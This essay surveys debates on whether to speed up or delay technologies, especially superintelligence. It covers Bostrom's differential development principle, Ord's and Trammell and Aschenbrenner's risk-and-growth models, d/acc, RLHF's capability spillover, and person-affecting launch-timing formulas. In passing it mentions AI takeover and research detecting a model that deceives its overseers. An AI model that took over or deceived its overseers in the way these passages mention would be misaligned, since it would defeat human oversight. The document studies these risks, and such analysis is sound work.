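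McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, applies the same test to estimates of the real risks. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Using figures from Ord's *The Precipice*, McAleese puts the combined risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 0.003% a year. If these were the only other dangers, a year of delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

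Engineered pandemics and other future technologies matter much more. Ord's estimates for them add up to a risk of about 8% this century. Spread evenly, that is a little under 0.1% a year, close to the figure in the table, and McAleese's one percentage point a year is still more than ten times larger. But the danger would not be spread evenly, and much of it might come in the few years after somebody invents a particular weapon. A delay that pushed superintelligence past that date could add substantial risk.

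The benefit of waiting probably also shrinks over time. Suppose the risk from superintelligence starts at 10% and halves every twenty years, while other dangers still add 0.1% a year. Delay then lowers total risk for about 37 years, until the risk from superintelligence has fallen to 2.8%. Further delay raises total risk. McAleese likewise expects alignment research to reach a point where another year of it removes less risk than the other technologies add.

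A similar model can favor developing AI sooner. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking project then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a calculation based on the 2008 Oxford conference survey. The median participant put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including five points from advanced AI. The other fourteen points, spread over 85 years, come to about 0.16 points a year. If twenty more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%, each year of research would remove an average of 0.125 points. With these numbers, developing AI earlier would slightly reduce the total risk.

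McAleese's figure for the yearly benefit of safety research is eight times as large as Open Philanthropy's, and this difference explains most of the disagreement. McAleese's figure is a guess, and Open Philanthropy offered its own only as an illustration. Neither is based on measurements of how quickly research makes AI safer. The Open Philanthropy post concludes only that the net effect of faster AI is unclear.

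Bostrom's preference for delay depends on other technologies posing little danger for now, which is also uncertain. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for an online reading group on his book, includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about $10^{22}$ stars but have seen no sign of a civilization spreading among them, so at least one step on the way to such a civilization must be very hard. If that step is still ahead of humanity, an AI takeover is unlikely to be it, because the AI would presumably spread visibly through space itself. Some other danger, probably one that comes before superintelligence, would have to stop civilizations. The argument doesn't apply if the hard step is already behind us, for example because life rarely begins. One member of the reading group replied that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet.

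Waiting is now a practical proposal as well as a theoretical one. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

### Speeding up everything at once

People who favor progress in general cannot avoid these comparisons by making everything go faster. Bostrom asks what would happen if literally everything sped up by the same factor, including weapons research, safety research, politics and daily life. The same events would happen in the same order, only sooner.

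A more realistic kind of acceleration speeds up technology and large political changes while leaving daily life at its usual pace. This shortens humanity's exposure to state risks such as nuclear war, but it also leaves fewer years to prepare for transition risks. Bostrom thinks preparation matters more, because state risk seems low enough at present that another decade of exposure would add little danger.

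Some dangers take years of experience to prepare for, while others mainly require insight. If nations must learn from experience to stop fighting wars, smarter scientists would only bring the next weapon sooner. Controlling a superintelligence may depend more on theory and foresight, since nobody can practice on one beforehand. Bostrom therefore tentatively favors enhancing human intelligence, even though it would also speed up AI. He expects trial and error to play a large role in building AI but a smaller one in solving the control problem, so exceptional ability should help more with the control problem.

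AI might speed up research without speeding up everything else. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a century's progress could happen in a decade. At ten times the historical pace, the six years between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and the bombing of Hiroshima would shrink to about seven months. AI could also design defenses faster, but clinical trials, factories and legislatures might not keep up. Work on defenses that depend on them would then have to start well before anyone had seen the threat.

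### Technologies that come in pairs

Some technologies cannot be sped up or delayed separately, because developing one strongly tends to lead to another. Bostrom calls this a technology coupling.

Bostrom's main example is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a detailed simulation of it on a computer. Even if emulations would be safer than AI because they would start with human values, government funding for them could backfire. The research would reveal much about how brains work, and engineers might use this knowledge to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's design without copying any particular person. Bostrom thinks this could be more dangerous than ordinary AI. If so, it would have been better to aim for ordinary AI than to fund emulation.

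Even if the research did produce emulations, humanity would face a second transition when the emulations or their owners built a more powerful AI. The emulations might handle it better than people would, since they could think faster, but humanity would have faced two transition risks instead of one.

Faster computer chips pose a similar problem. They help medicine and communications, but they also bring AI sooner and let developers rely more on brute force and less on understanding. Bostrom thinks faster hardware progress is, on balance, undesirable from the impersonal view. McAleese adds that cheap hardware would let more groups build a superintelligence, including some that could not afford a safety team. Holding back AI while chips keep improving could therefore make AI more dangerous when it arrives.

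### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Later writers have tried to make Bostrom's principle usable by funders and regulators. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues present it as an addition to existing efforts to make innovation responsible, which mostly consider one technology at a time. They advise governments and funders to look at how technologies affect one another, delay those that increase risk, and advance those that reduce it or provide the same benefit more safely. They cite clean energy as a precedent. In the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), they propose extending the approach to synthetic biology and AI.

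Anders Sandberg, one of the coauthors, separates the helpful technologies into three kinds in a chapter of his own, *Differential Technology Development*:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Examples are carbon capture at a power plant and the electronic locks that the United States began putting on nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology as it is and reduce the harm it does, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
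- Substitute technologies make the dangerous one less necessary, as solar power does with coal.

Solar power is Sandberg's best evidence that deliberate support can change how fast a technology arrives. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total quantity shipped has doubled, so early subsidies made prices fall sooner. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program also sped up their technologies, probably by a decade or more, but they used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race, and few protective technologies will get that kind of support.

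Sandberg also gives a reason to expect speeding up good technologies to be easier than stopping bad ones. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of backing a project, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$. A dangerous project can therefore go ahead because of one funder's misjudgment, even if the others all refuse, but a protective project also needs only one willing funder. This argument applies to starting projects, though, and a defense that everyone must adopt needs much wider agreement.

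Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularized a more political version. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he calls it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants faster progress on technologies that help people protect themselves, such as clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking whether claims are true. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included surveillance, because it makes regulations easier to enforce, but Buterin prefers defenses that do not require trusting a central authority.

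In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin grants that defenses may not be ready in time if superintelligence arrives soon. He suggests making AI users, developers and others legally liable for harm. If that is not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. So even an advocate of acceleration wants a way to delay the dangerous technology as well as advance the protective ones.

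Encryption is the clearest current case of building the defense first. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption in August 2024, before anyone had built such a computer. In March 2025 it chose a backup method, HQC, that relies on different mathematics from its main method, in case somebody finds a weakness in the main one. Being early matters because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once they have the computer, so anything that must stay secret for twenty years needs the new encryption twenty years before that computer exists.

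This case was unusually favorable. Shor's result identified the exact threat decades ahead, and governments and companies had secrets to protect. Biotechnology is harder, because a defense against one pathogen may not work against the next. Sandberg suggests vaccines that cover a whole class of pathogens, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening that only compares orders with a list of known pathogens could miss a new one.

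### Knowing which technologies are protective

The policy depends on knowing in advance which technologies reduce risk, and Nielsen doubts that people often can. Many analysts warned that the missile shield President Reagan proposed in the 1980s would make nuclear war more likely, even though such a shield seems purely defensive, because a country that could block retaliation would have less to fear from striking first. Devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, or help governments control people. Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who keeps it for his own side.

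Experts have made serious mistakes in predicting the effects of new technologies. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, thought it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors allowed Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing stealth bombers.

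Sandberg, who recounts both mistakes, replies that prediction is easier in some conditions. Sometimes the danger follows from the technology's defining feature. Before anyone built nuclear weapons, physicists could tell that they would be far more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Other technologies improve gradually or spread slowly, so people can see the harm while it is still small. Prediction is least reliable for general-purpose technologies with many indirect effects. AI is one of these, so the principle is a clearer guide to particular AI safety methods than to AI as a whole.

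Open Philanthropy thought its ability to predict such effects was "highly limited" and presumed by default that economic and technological development is good. It still considered the question worth some study, in case a particular consideration proved strong enough to change its priorities. The post also explains that a plan can fail if it changes when a technology arrives but not the order of arrival. If advanced AI would arrive in 2050 and nanotechnology in 2060, bringing AI forward to 2045 would not reduce the risk from nanotechnology, because AI was already coming first.

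Nielsen considers, but does not adopt, a policy of giving up on long-range forecasts and responding to problems only when they are imminent or well understood. This would be a poor policy for a danger that leaves no time to respond. He instead recommends that several independent groups judge whether a technology is protective and reassess it regularly. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer defenses with direct effects, such as better protective equipment, over schemes that depend on a long chain of predictions.

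### When safety research speeds up AI

AI alignment research looks like an obvious technology to accelerate. McAleese lists it among the few actions that are very likely to help in a wide range of scenarios, and considers it unlikely to backfire. Critics object that some alignment research also makes AI more capable or more profitable, which attracts investment and brings dangerous systems sooner.

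Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it as a step toward alignment. It also made language models much more useful and contributed to the success of ChatGPT. The safety and commercial benefits overlap because a system that does what its users intend is both better aligned and easier to sell.

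The delay calculation can be used to judge such work. Suppose a research project lowers the risk from superintelligence by half a percentage point but makes it arrive a year sooner. On McAleese's estimate, the lost year of preparation adds a full point of risk, while a year's less exposure to other technologies removes about a tenth of a point, so the project would do more harm than good. On Open Philanthropy's illustrative figures, the lost year of preparation adds only 0.125 points and the reduced exposure removes 0.16, so the same project would be clearly worthwhile. The more valuable people think time is for safety, the more they should worry that such research will bring superintelligence sooner.

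Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that it had a modest effect on the pace of AI, and that avoiding it would at best have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with faster and more abrupt progress later. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions, so safety researchers who do it first may bring that ability forward only slightly. By the same reasoning, they can claim less credit for the safety benefit, since companies would soon have produced that too.

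Researchers can also choose projects with less commercial value to developers. A test that detects whether a model is deceiving its overseers probably speeds up AI less than a method that makes the model better at its work. Most projects will have some effect on capabilities, but a small effect need not rule a project out. Even on McAleese's estimate, a project that brought superintelligence one week closer would have to lower the risk from superintelligence by only about 0.02 percentage points to be worth doing.

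## The case that faster progress lowers total risk

Bostrom and McAleese value delay because it gives people time to prepare, but advocates of progress see it mainly as a loss. Science, technology and better institutions have made most people's lives longer, freer and richer, and if this continues, each year will usually be better than the one before. If a burst of discovery moved every kind of progress forward by a year, including moral and political progress, people would reach every later improvement a year sooner, so the whole future would seem to get better.

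Ord (2024), in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, replies that this depends on how humanity's future ends. As his formulas showed, if the end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's standard of life with one at the final standard. But if progress itself causes the end, for example through an invention that soon kills everyone, the end comes a year sooner and humanity loses a year without gaining a better one.

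Suppose humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, for a total of 15. If all progress happens a year earlier and the end date stays the same, the five years are worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity gets only 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. The first four years each gain one unit, but the fifth year, which was worth 5 units, is lost.

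The loss outweighs the gain however fast life improves, so long as a year at today's standard is worth having. The total gain from the improvements is the difference between the final standard and today's, but the lost year is worth the full final standard. Humanity therefore ends up worse off by one year at today's standard. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

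Ord thinks economists have missed the problem because they usually model progress as continuing forever, so there is always more future to bring forward. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never comes due. Economists who discount later well-being could still favor faster progress, but they would be justifying a benefit to people now by giving little weight to the later people who lose by it.

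Ord does not claim that advancing progress is bad or try to judge which kind of ending is more likely. His argument is compatible with progress being better than stasis. He is open to advancing only some kinds of progress, but warns that this may be uncomfortable for advocates of progress. If advancing everything did harm and advancing certain parts did good, advancing the remaining parts would do even more harm than advancing everything. He suspects that technological and economic progress might be among the harmful parts, and that moral and institutional progress might be the ones to promote.

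A blog post in reply, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, argues for betting on the fixed end date. A civilization that lasts until some external event destroys it has probably spread through space and governed itself well, so its future probably holds much more value. Ord's formulas show how good this bet is. Let $p$ be the probability that the end date is fixed, $v_0$ the value of a year now and $v_\tau$ the value of a year at the end. Moving progress forward by a year then changes the expected value of the future by

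$$p\,(v_\tau - v_0) - (1-p)\,v_0 = p\,v_\tau - v_0.$$

If the final year would be ten times as valuable as this one, progress is worth advancing as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed. That threshold is low, but it applies only if the burst of progress does not itself change that chance. The post concedes that faster progress could make a self-inflicted end more likely, and even a small increase in that likelihood could mean losing far more than a single year.

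### Less time in danger

In Ord's second case, reaching a particular stage of technology is certain to end humanity. State risks, such as the risk from nuclear arsenals, differ because humanity may get past them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that when risky technologies already exist, further progress can make survival more likely.

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of their paper alone. In that 2019 draft, which became a 2020 working paper, the danger grows with how much the world consumes and shrinks with how much it spends on safety. Philip Trammell, an economist, joined him for the 2024 versions, which instead relate danger to the level of technology and add an analysis of transition risk. The 2024 working paper concluded that acceleration typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs. The December 2025 version concludes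 more cautiously that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

The December 2024 version sets out the basic model. Let $A_t$ be the level of technology at time $t$, and let $\delta(A)$ be the hazard rate at level $A$. Cumulative risk $X$ is the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time, and the chance $S_\infty$ that humanity never destroys itself depends only on that area:

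$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt, \qquad S_\infty = e^{-X}.$$

The same area can be added up by level of technology instead of by year:

$$X = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA.$$

Here $\dot A$ is the speed at which technology passes through level $A$. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time humanity spends there, so doubling the speed halves the contribution of every level, however dangerous it is.

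For example, suppose humanity needs a century to get through a dangerous stage in which the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year. The total risk is $1 - 0.998^{100} \approx 18.1\%$. If progress goes twice as fast, the stage lasts fifty years and the total risk falls to 9.5%.

In this model, faster progress lowers total risk even while new technology is making the world more dangerous. People would have faced the same dangers anyway, and acceleration gets them past those dangers sooner. It also raises next year's hazard rate, so people living through it may conclude that it was a mistake. The benefit depends on technology staying ahead of its old schedule. If technology surges ahead and then stalls until the old schedule catches up, humanity enters the more dangerous stage early without leaving it early, and total risk rises.

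The model also implies that humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. Suppose the rate is 1% a year today and halves each time the level of technology doubles. If technology grows by 2% a year, cumulative risk is $0.01/0.02 = 0.5$, and the chance of survival is about 61%. At 4% growth, the chance of survival is about 78%. If technology instead rises by a fixed amount each year, the hazard rate falls too slowly, cumulative risk grows without limit, and a catastrophe is certain.

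A catastrophe is also certain if technology stops for good at any level where some hazard remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might then be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

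These conclusions sound more urgent than they are because they concern an infinite future. A civilization that stagnated at a hazard rate of one in a million per year would be doomed in the model, but it would last a million years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that when a catastrophe is certain in any case, faster progress can make it happen sooner. Ord's worry then applies, because the added speed does not make survival any more likely.

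### How wealth could buy safety

The basic model gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that even if inventions have been making the world more dangerous, the trend might reverse, because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety.

In the second version of their model, $A$ is also the most that society could consume. A planner chooses the fraction $x$ that people actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard rate is

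$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0, \quad \beta > 1,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is a constant. Because $\alpha$ is positive, better technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. Because $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, society can make itself safer by holding consumption steady and devoting everything it gains from new technology to safety. The condition $\beta > 1$ means that safety efforts have diminishing returns.

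The planner's choice depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If $\gamma$ is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about 35% as much to someone who is twice as rich. A poor society gains a lot from consuming more and has less to lose, so it adopts risky technologies as they appear. As it grows richer, it gains less from extra goods and has a more valuable future to protect, so it sacrifices more for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. Economists call a curve of this shape a Kuznets curve, and some had already proposed one for pollution, which may rise while a country industrializes and fall once its people can afford cleaner air.

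In this model, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely if and only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1. The macroeconomic estimates that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite are consistent with a value above 1. The result holds at any positive discount rate, so the planner need not care much about the distant future. A planner who expects faster growth also takes more care immediately, because a richer future is worth more effort to protect.

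Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation that begins in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, $\gamma$ is 1.5, and today's hazard rate is about 0.1% a year, the figure from the Stern Review. The hazard rate peaks around 2049, and humanity's chance of surviving from 2024 onward is about 65%. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

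That is a small benefit from a very large acceleration. If the acceleration itself carried a one-off risk of more than about 1.1%, it would do more harm than good. Wealth also improves safety slowly. With these parameters, the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because some of the parameters were chosen to make the curve easy to see.

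The planner in the simulation also makes no sacrifice for safety until the hazard rate peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this feature potentially unappealing, but explain that a slightly different formula, in which the first spending on safety is extremely effective, would remove it without changing the long-run result.

The same economics can support spending on safety instead of growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes the argument that if societies give safety more weight as they get richer, safety already deserves more consideration than faster growth, other things being equal.

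### When haste adds its own risk

So far, the examples have included only state risk, but haste may also increase transition risk. Suppose that the century in the earlier example ends with a transition that carries a 10% risk. At the ordinary speed, total risk is

$$1 - 0.998^{100} \times 0.90 \approx 26.3\%.$$

Doubling the speed would lower the total risk from 26.3% to 18.6% if the transition stayed equally dangerous. But if going faster raises the transition risk to 20%, the total is $1 - 0.998^{50} \times 0.80 \approx 27.6\%$, which is higher than at the original speed.

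The table extends the example to other speeds, on the assumption that the transition risk is proportional to the speed of progress.

| Speed of progress | Years in danger | State risk | Transition risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 | 33.0% | 5% | 36.3% |
| Ordinary | 100 | 18.1% | 10% | 26.3% |
| 1.3 times | 77 | 14.3% | 13% | 25.4% |
| Double | 50 | 9.5% | 20% | 27.6% |
| Four times | 25 | 4.9% | 40% | 42.9% |

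The safest speed here is about 1.3 times the ordinary one. With different numbers it could be below the ordinary speed, but it could not be zero, because at zero speed humanity would stay in danger forever. This is what Trammell and Aschenbrenner mean when they say that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to choose between wealth and safety. The result does not show whether the world is above or below that rate.

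The argument also gives little reason to reject a temporary pause. In the example, a world that stopped forever would avoid the transition, and its accumulated risk would not exceed the 25.4% minimum for about 146 years. A ten-year pause followed by progress at the safest speed would add only about 1.5 percentage points to total risk. If people used those ten years to lower the transition risk by two points, that would be enough to offset the added risk.

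2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, draws a much stronger conclusion from the paper. It tells executives that waiting cannot eliminate risk and that they should outrun it. Yet it also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate can then be finite, as it is in the table.

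The December 2024 version analyzes transition risk by multiplying the hazard rate by $\dot A^{\zeta}$, where $\dot A$ is the speed of progress. If $\zeta$ is 1 and policy is fixed, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so total risk stays the same. This matches the economist Chad Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology is like another pull of the trigger. If $\zeta$ is greater than 1, doing several dangerous experiments at once is riskier than doing them one after another, so acceleration raises total risk.

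An ideal planner changes this result. Once the planner is already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

$$\zeta < 1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma - 1}.$$

With the simulation's values of $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, the limit is still 1 before the planner starts making sacrifices, but afterwards it is 5, which would leave a lot of room for haste. But in the formula, safety takes unusually little sacrifice when many experiments happen at once, because one sacrifice protects against all of them. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens works that way, while protective equipment does not, since every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they have overemphasized this advantage and that their model is "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

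### Can wealth buy enough safety?

Thorstad doubts that risk will soon fall to a very low level, though he considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments that it will. He objects that Aschenbrenner's original model ties risk to consumption, while technology drives the worst risks. Consumption is a reasonable measure of climate risk, because people burn fuel to produce what they consume. But those who think existential risk is high worry most about AI and engineered pathogens, and these dangers grow with technical knowledge.

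The difference matters because a society can move workers from making consumer goods to improving safety, but safety may require inventions that create new dangers. Thorstad gives the example of a large asteroid, which no amount of extra labor could stop with today's technology. A technology that could push asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it.

There is some reason to use consumption as a stand-in for technology, since a weapon design kills nobody until someone builds the weapon. Still, Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed the model, and they write in the 2024 version that they believe it is robust to Thorstad's criticism. The hazard rate now depends on technology, which answers the first part of his objection. The second part still applies to the condition that $\beta$ be greater than $\alpha$, which guarantees that society can always buy more safety without reducing consumption.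 If the condition is false, the only policy that can prevent a catastrophe in the model is reducing consumption to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not measure $\alpha$ or $\beta$, so it remains an assumption that wealth can buy safety faster than technology creates danger.

Thorstad also doubts that governments would choose the ideal policy even if they could afford it. Every country benefits when another pays to reduce a global risk, so each has a reason to let others pay. Elections also reward quick results. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their conclusion, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that current policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

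Acceleration can turn out very badly when policy does not respond to it. Suppose that the hazard rate is $A_t x_t$, that technology follows $A_t = (1+t)^k$, and that safety measures improve on their own timetable, so that $x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$. The hazard rate is then $(1+t)^{k-2}$. If $k$ is less than 1, cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive. If acceleration raises $k$ above 1, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

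The paper gives little support to people who want both faster technology and light regulation, because growth makes the future safer in the second model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that if the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes heavy AI regulation, thinks society should never sacrifice much consumption for safety, their paper provides no reason to agree.

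### Why the result does not carry over directly to AI

The newsletter post *AI acceleration* presents acceleration as the solution to AI risk and uses the paper to explain why going faster may be safer. But the paper's basic result assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up in the same proportion. Speeding up AI alone could bring a dangerous technology sooner while laws, international agreements and safety research advance no faster than before, as in the example where policy does not respond. The paper also notes that differential development in biotechnology may reduce the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research would.

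AI is also a standard example of transition risk, which faster progress could raise or lower. In their 2025 conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate it with a frontier virology laboratory and an AI whose impact is immediate but unknown. The extra danger from a hurried transition to superintelligence could easily exceed the gain from speed that they calculate for technologies in general.

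The Kuznets curve may also be too slow to help. At 2% growth, income takes 35 years to double, and governments then need time to turn the new wealth into safety. The AI Futures Project estimates that, at full speed, AI would go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all intellectual work in a year and a half. Such AI might make people rich very quickly, but the danger would arrive at the same time as the wealth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes another way the mechanism could fail. If an AI's values become fixed before people realize that growth is raising the risk, people may not take the safety measures that greater wealth would have paid for.

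Still, faster progress has some advantage even for AI, because dangerous AI systems can pose a state risk for as long as they are in use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models both kinds of risk and points out that slowing down spreads the same advances over a longer period. This prolongs the state risk and does not by itself reduce the transition risk.

A related model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), allows a rough comparison. In its main scenario, full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, half of it from state risk. If development took twice as long and people learned nothing more about safety, the state risk would double, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 87.5%. But an extra year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. If that year came at the start, it would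 lower the chance of catastrophe to about 39%, not counting any risk during that year.

The 75% figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment rather than a measurement. The benefit of research is also assumed, and Gan observes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. If it lowers the hazard very little, slowing AI could increase total risk, consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model. If it works as well as these scenarios assume, the time that faster AI would save is worth much less than the safety research people could have done in that time.

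## The case for building superintelligence soon, for people alive today

Ten more years without superintelligence would do very little harm to humanity's long-run future, but many people alive today would die in that time. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse aging, an earlier launch might save them. In his 2026 paper on the best time to build superintelligence, Bostrom asks how much danger would be worth accepting for their sake. He takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

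Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. A patient with severe heart disease is much more likely to die on the day of the operation than on any ordinary day, but the operation may still be the right choice because the disease will probably kill the patient soon anyway. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, which a person can refuse to play without giving anything up. People who refuse superintelligence will still die of age and disease, at a rate of about 170,000 a day, so Bostrom answers the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

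The idea goes back to the last part of Bostrom's 2003 essay on astronomical waste. He wrote that, on a person-affecting view, the main harm of extinction would be the loss of perhaps 40 years of life for each of the six billion people then alive. If none of them could live to enjoy a spacefaring civilization, preventing extinction would be very important, comparable to ending poverty or disease, but it would not override everything else. However, he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of the necessary medical breakthroughs below about 1%. He concluded that someone who cares about existing people should emphasize speed, and weigh those people's risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

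### Launching now or never

The simplest model in the 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

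Let $x$ be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97.1\%.$$

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the threshold would be $1 - 40/60 \approx 33.3\%$. If life also got better, so that each year after the launch was worth two ordinary years, the thresholds would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

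The 97.1% threshold holds only if everyone gets the longer life. One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested that only billionaires might. If 1% of people lived another 1,400 years and the rest lived another 40, the average would be 53.6 more years, and the threshold would fall to about 25%.

### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, after more safety work. Let $m_0$ be the yearly risk of death before the launch and $m_1$ the yearly risk after a successful one, so that life expectancy after success is $1/m_1$ years. Let $p$ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose safety work makes this chance fall from $p$ at a continuous rate $k$ for later launches.

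Waiting a little longer gives people some more ordinary life and a safer launch, but some of them die before it happens. Per year of waiting, the gains and the loss are equal when

$$1 + \frac{k\,p}{m_1} = \frac{m_0\,(1-p)}{m_1}.$$

The left side is one year of ordinary life plus the life expectancy gained from lower risk. The right side is the life expectancy lost by people who die just before a launch that would have saved them. Solving for $p$ gives a simple rule, which is to launch when the risk has fallen to

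$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}.$$

With Bostrom's numbers, $m_0$ is 1/40 and $m_1$ is 1/1,400. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, $k = -\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$, and the threshold is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and a risk that starts at 20% takes about eight months. These are the waits in his own table. The rule is a rearrangement of the formula in his appendix, which gives the best launch date for a starting risk $p_0$:

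$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+k)}{m_0-m_1}\right).$$

If safety never improves, $k$ is zero and the threshold goes back to 97.1%. In the case that starts at 50%, launching immediately would give people an average of 700 more years, and waiting 9.4 years would raise this to about 910.

The best wait depends heavily on how fast safety improves, which is a disputed matter in its own right. From a 50% start, it is best to launch immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and less than two years if it falls by 90%. Slow progress makes waiting nearly useless, and fast progress finishes the job early. The long waits come from a very high starting risk combined with slow progress. (One of these is wrong in the published table. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but a reader who reran Bostrom's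 model got 31.4, which is what the formula gives.)

The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay, because it uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today are fairly young, so their death rate starts low and rises as they age. The rule depends on the death rate at the time of the decision. If 1% of today's people were dying each year by then, the threshold would be about 8% instead of 18.6%, and the wait from a 50% start would be about 17 years instead of 9.4.

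### Discounting, better lives and dislike of gambles

The basic model counts a year of life a thousand years from now as fully as next year. Bostrom therefore also considers people who care less about benefits the later they come. At a discount rate $\rho$ of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth only about 33 years of life today, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The threshold for launching now rather than never then drops from 97.1% to about 44%. The timing rule becomes

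$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + \rho + k},$$

which is 15.1% when safety improves by 10% a year.

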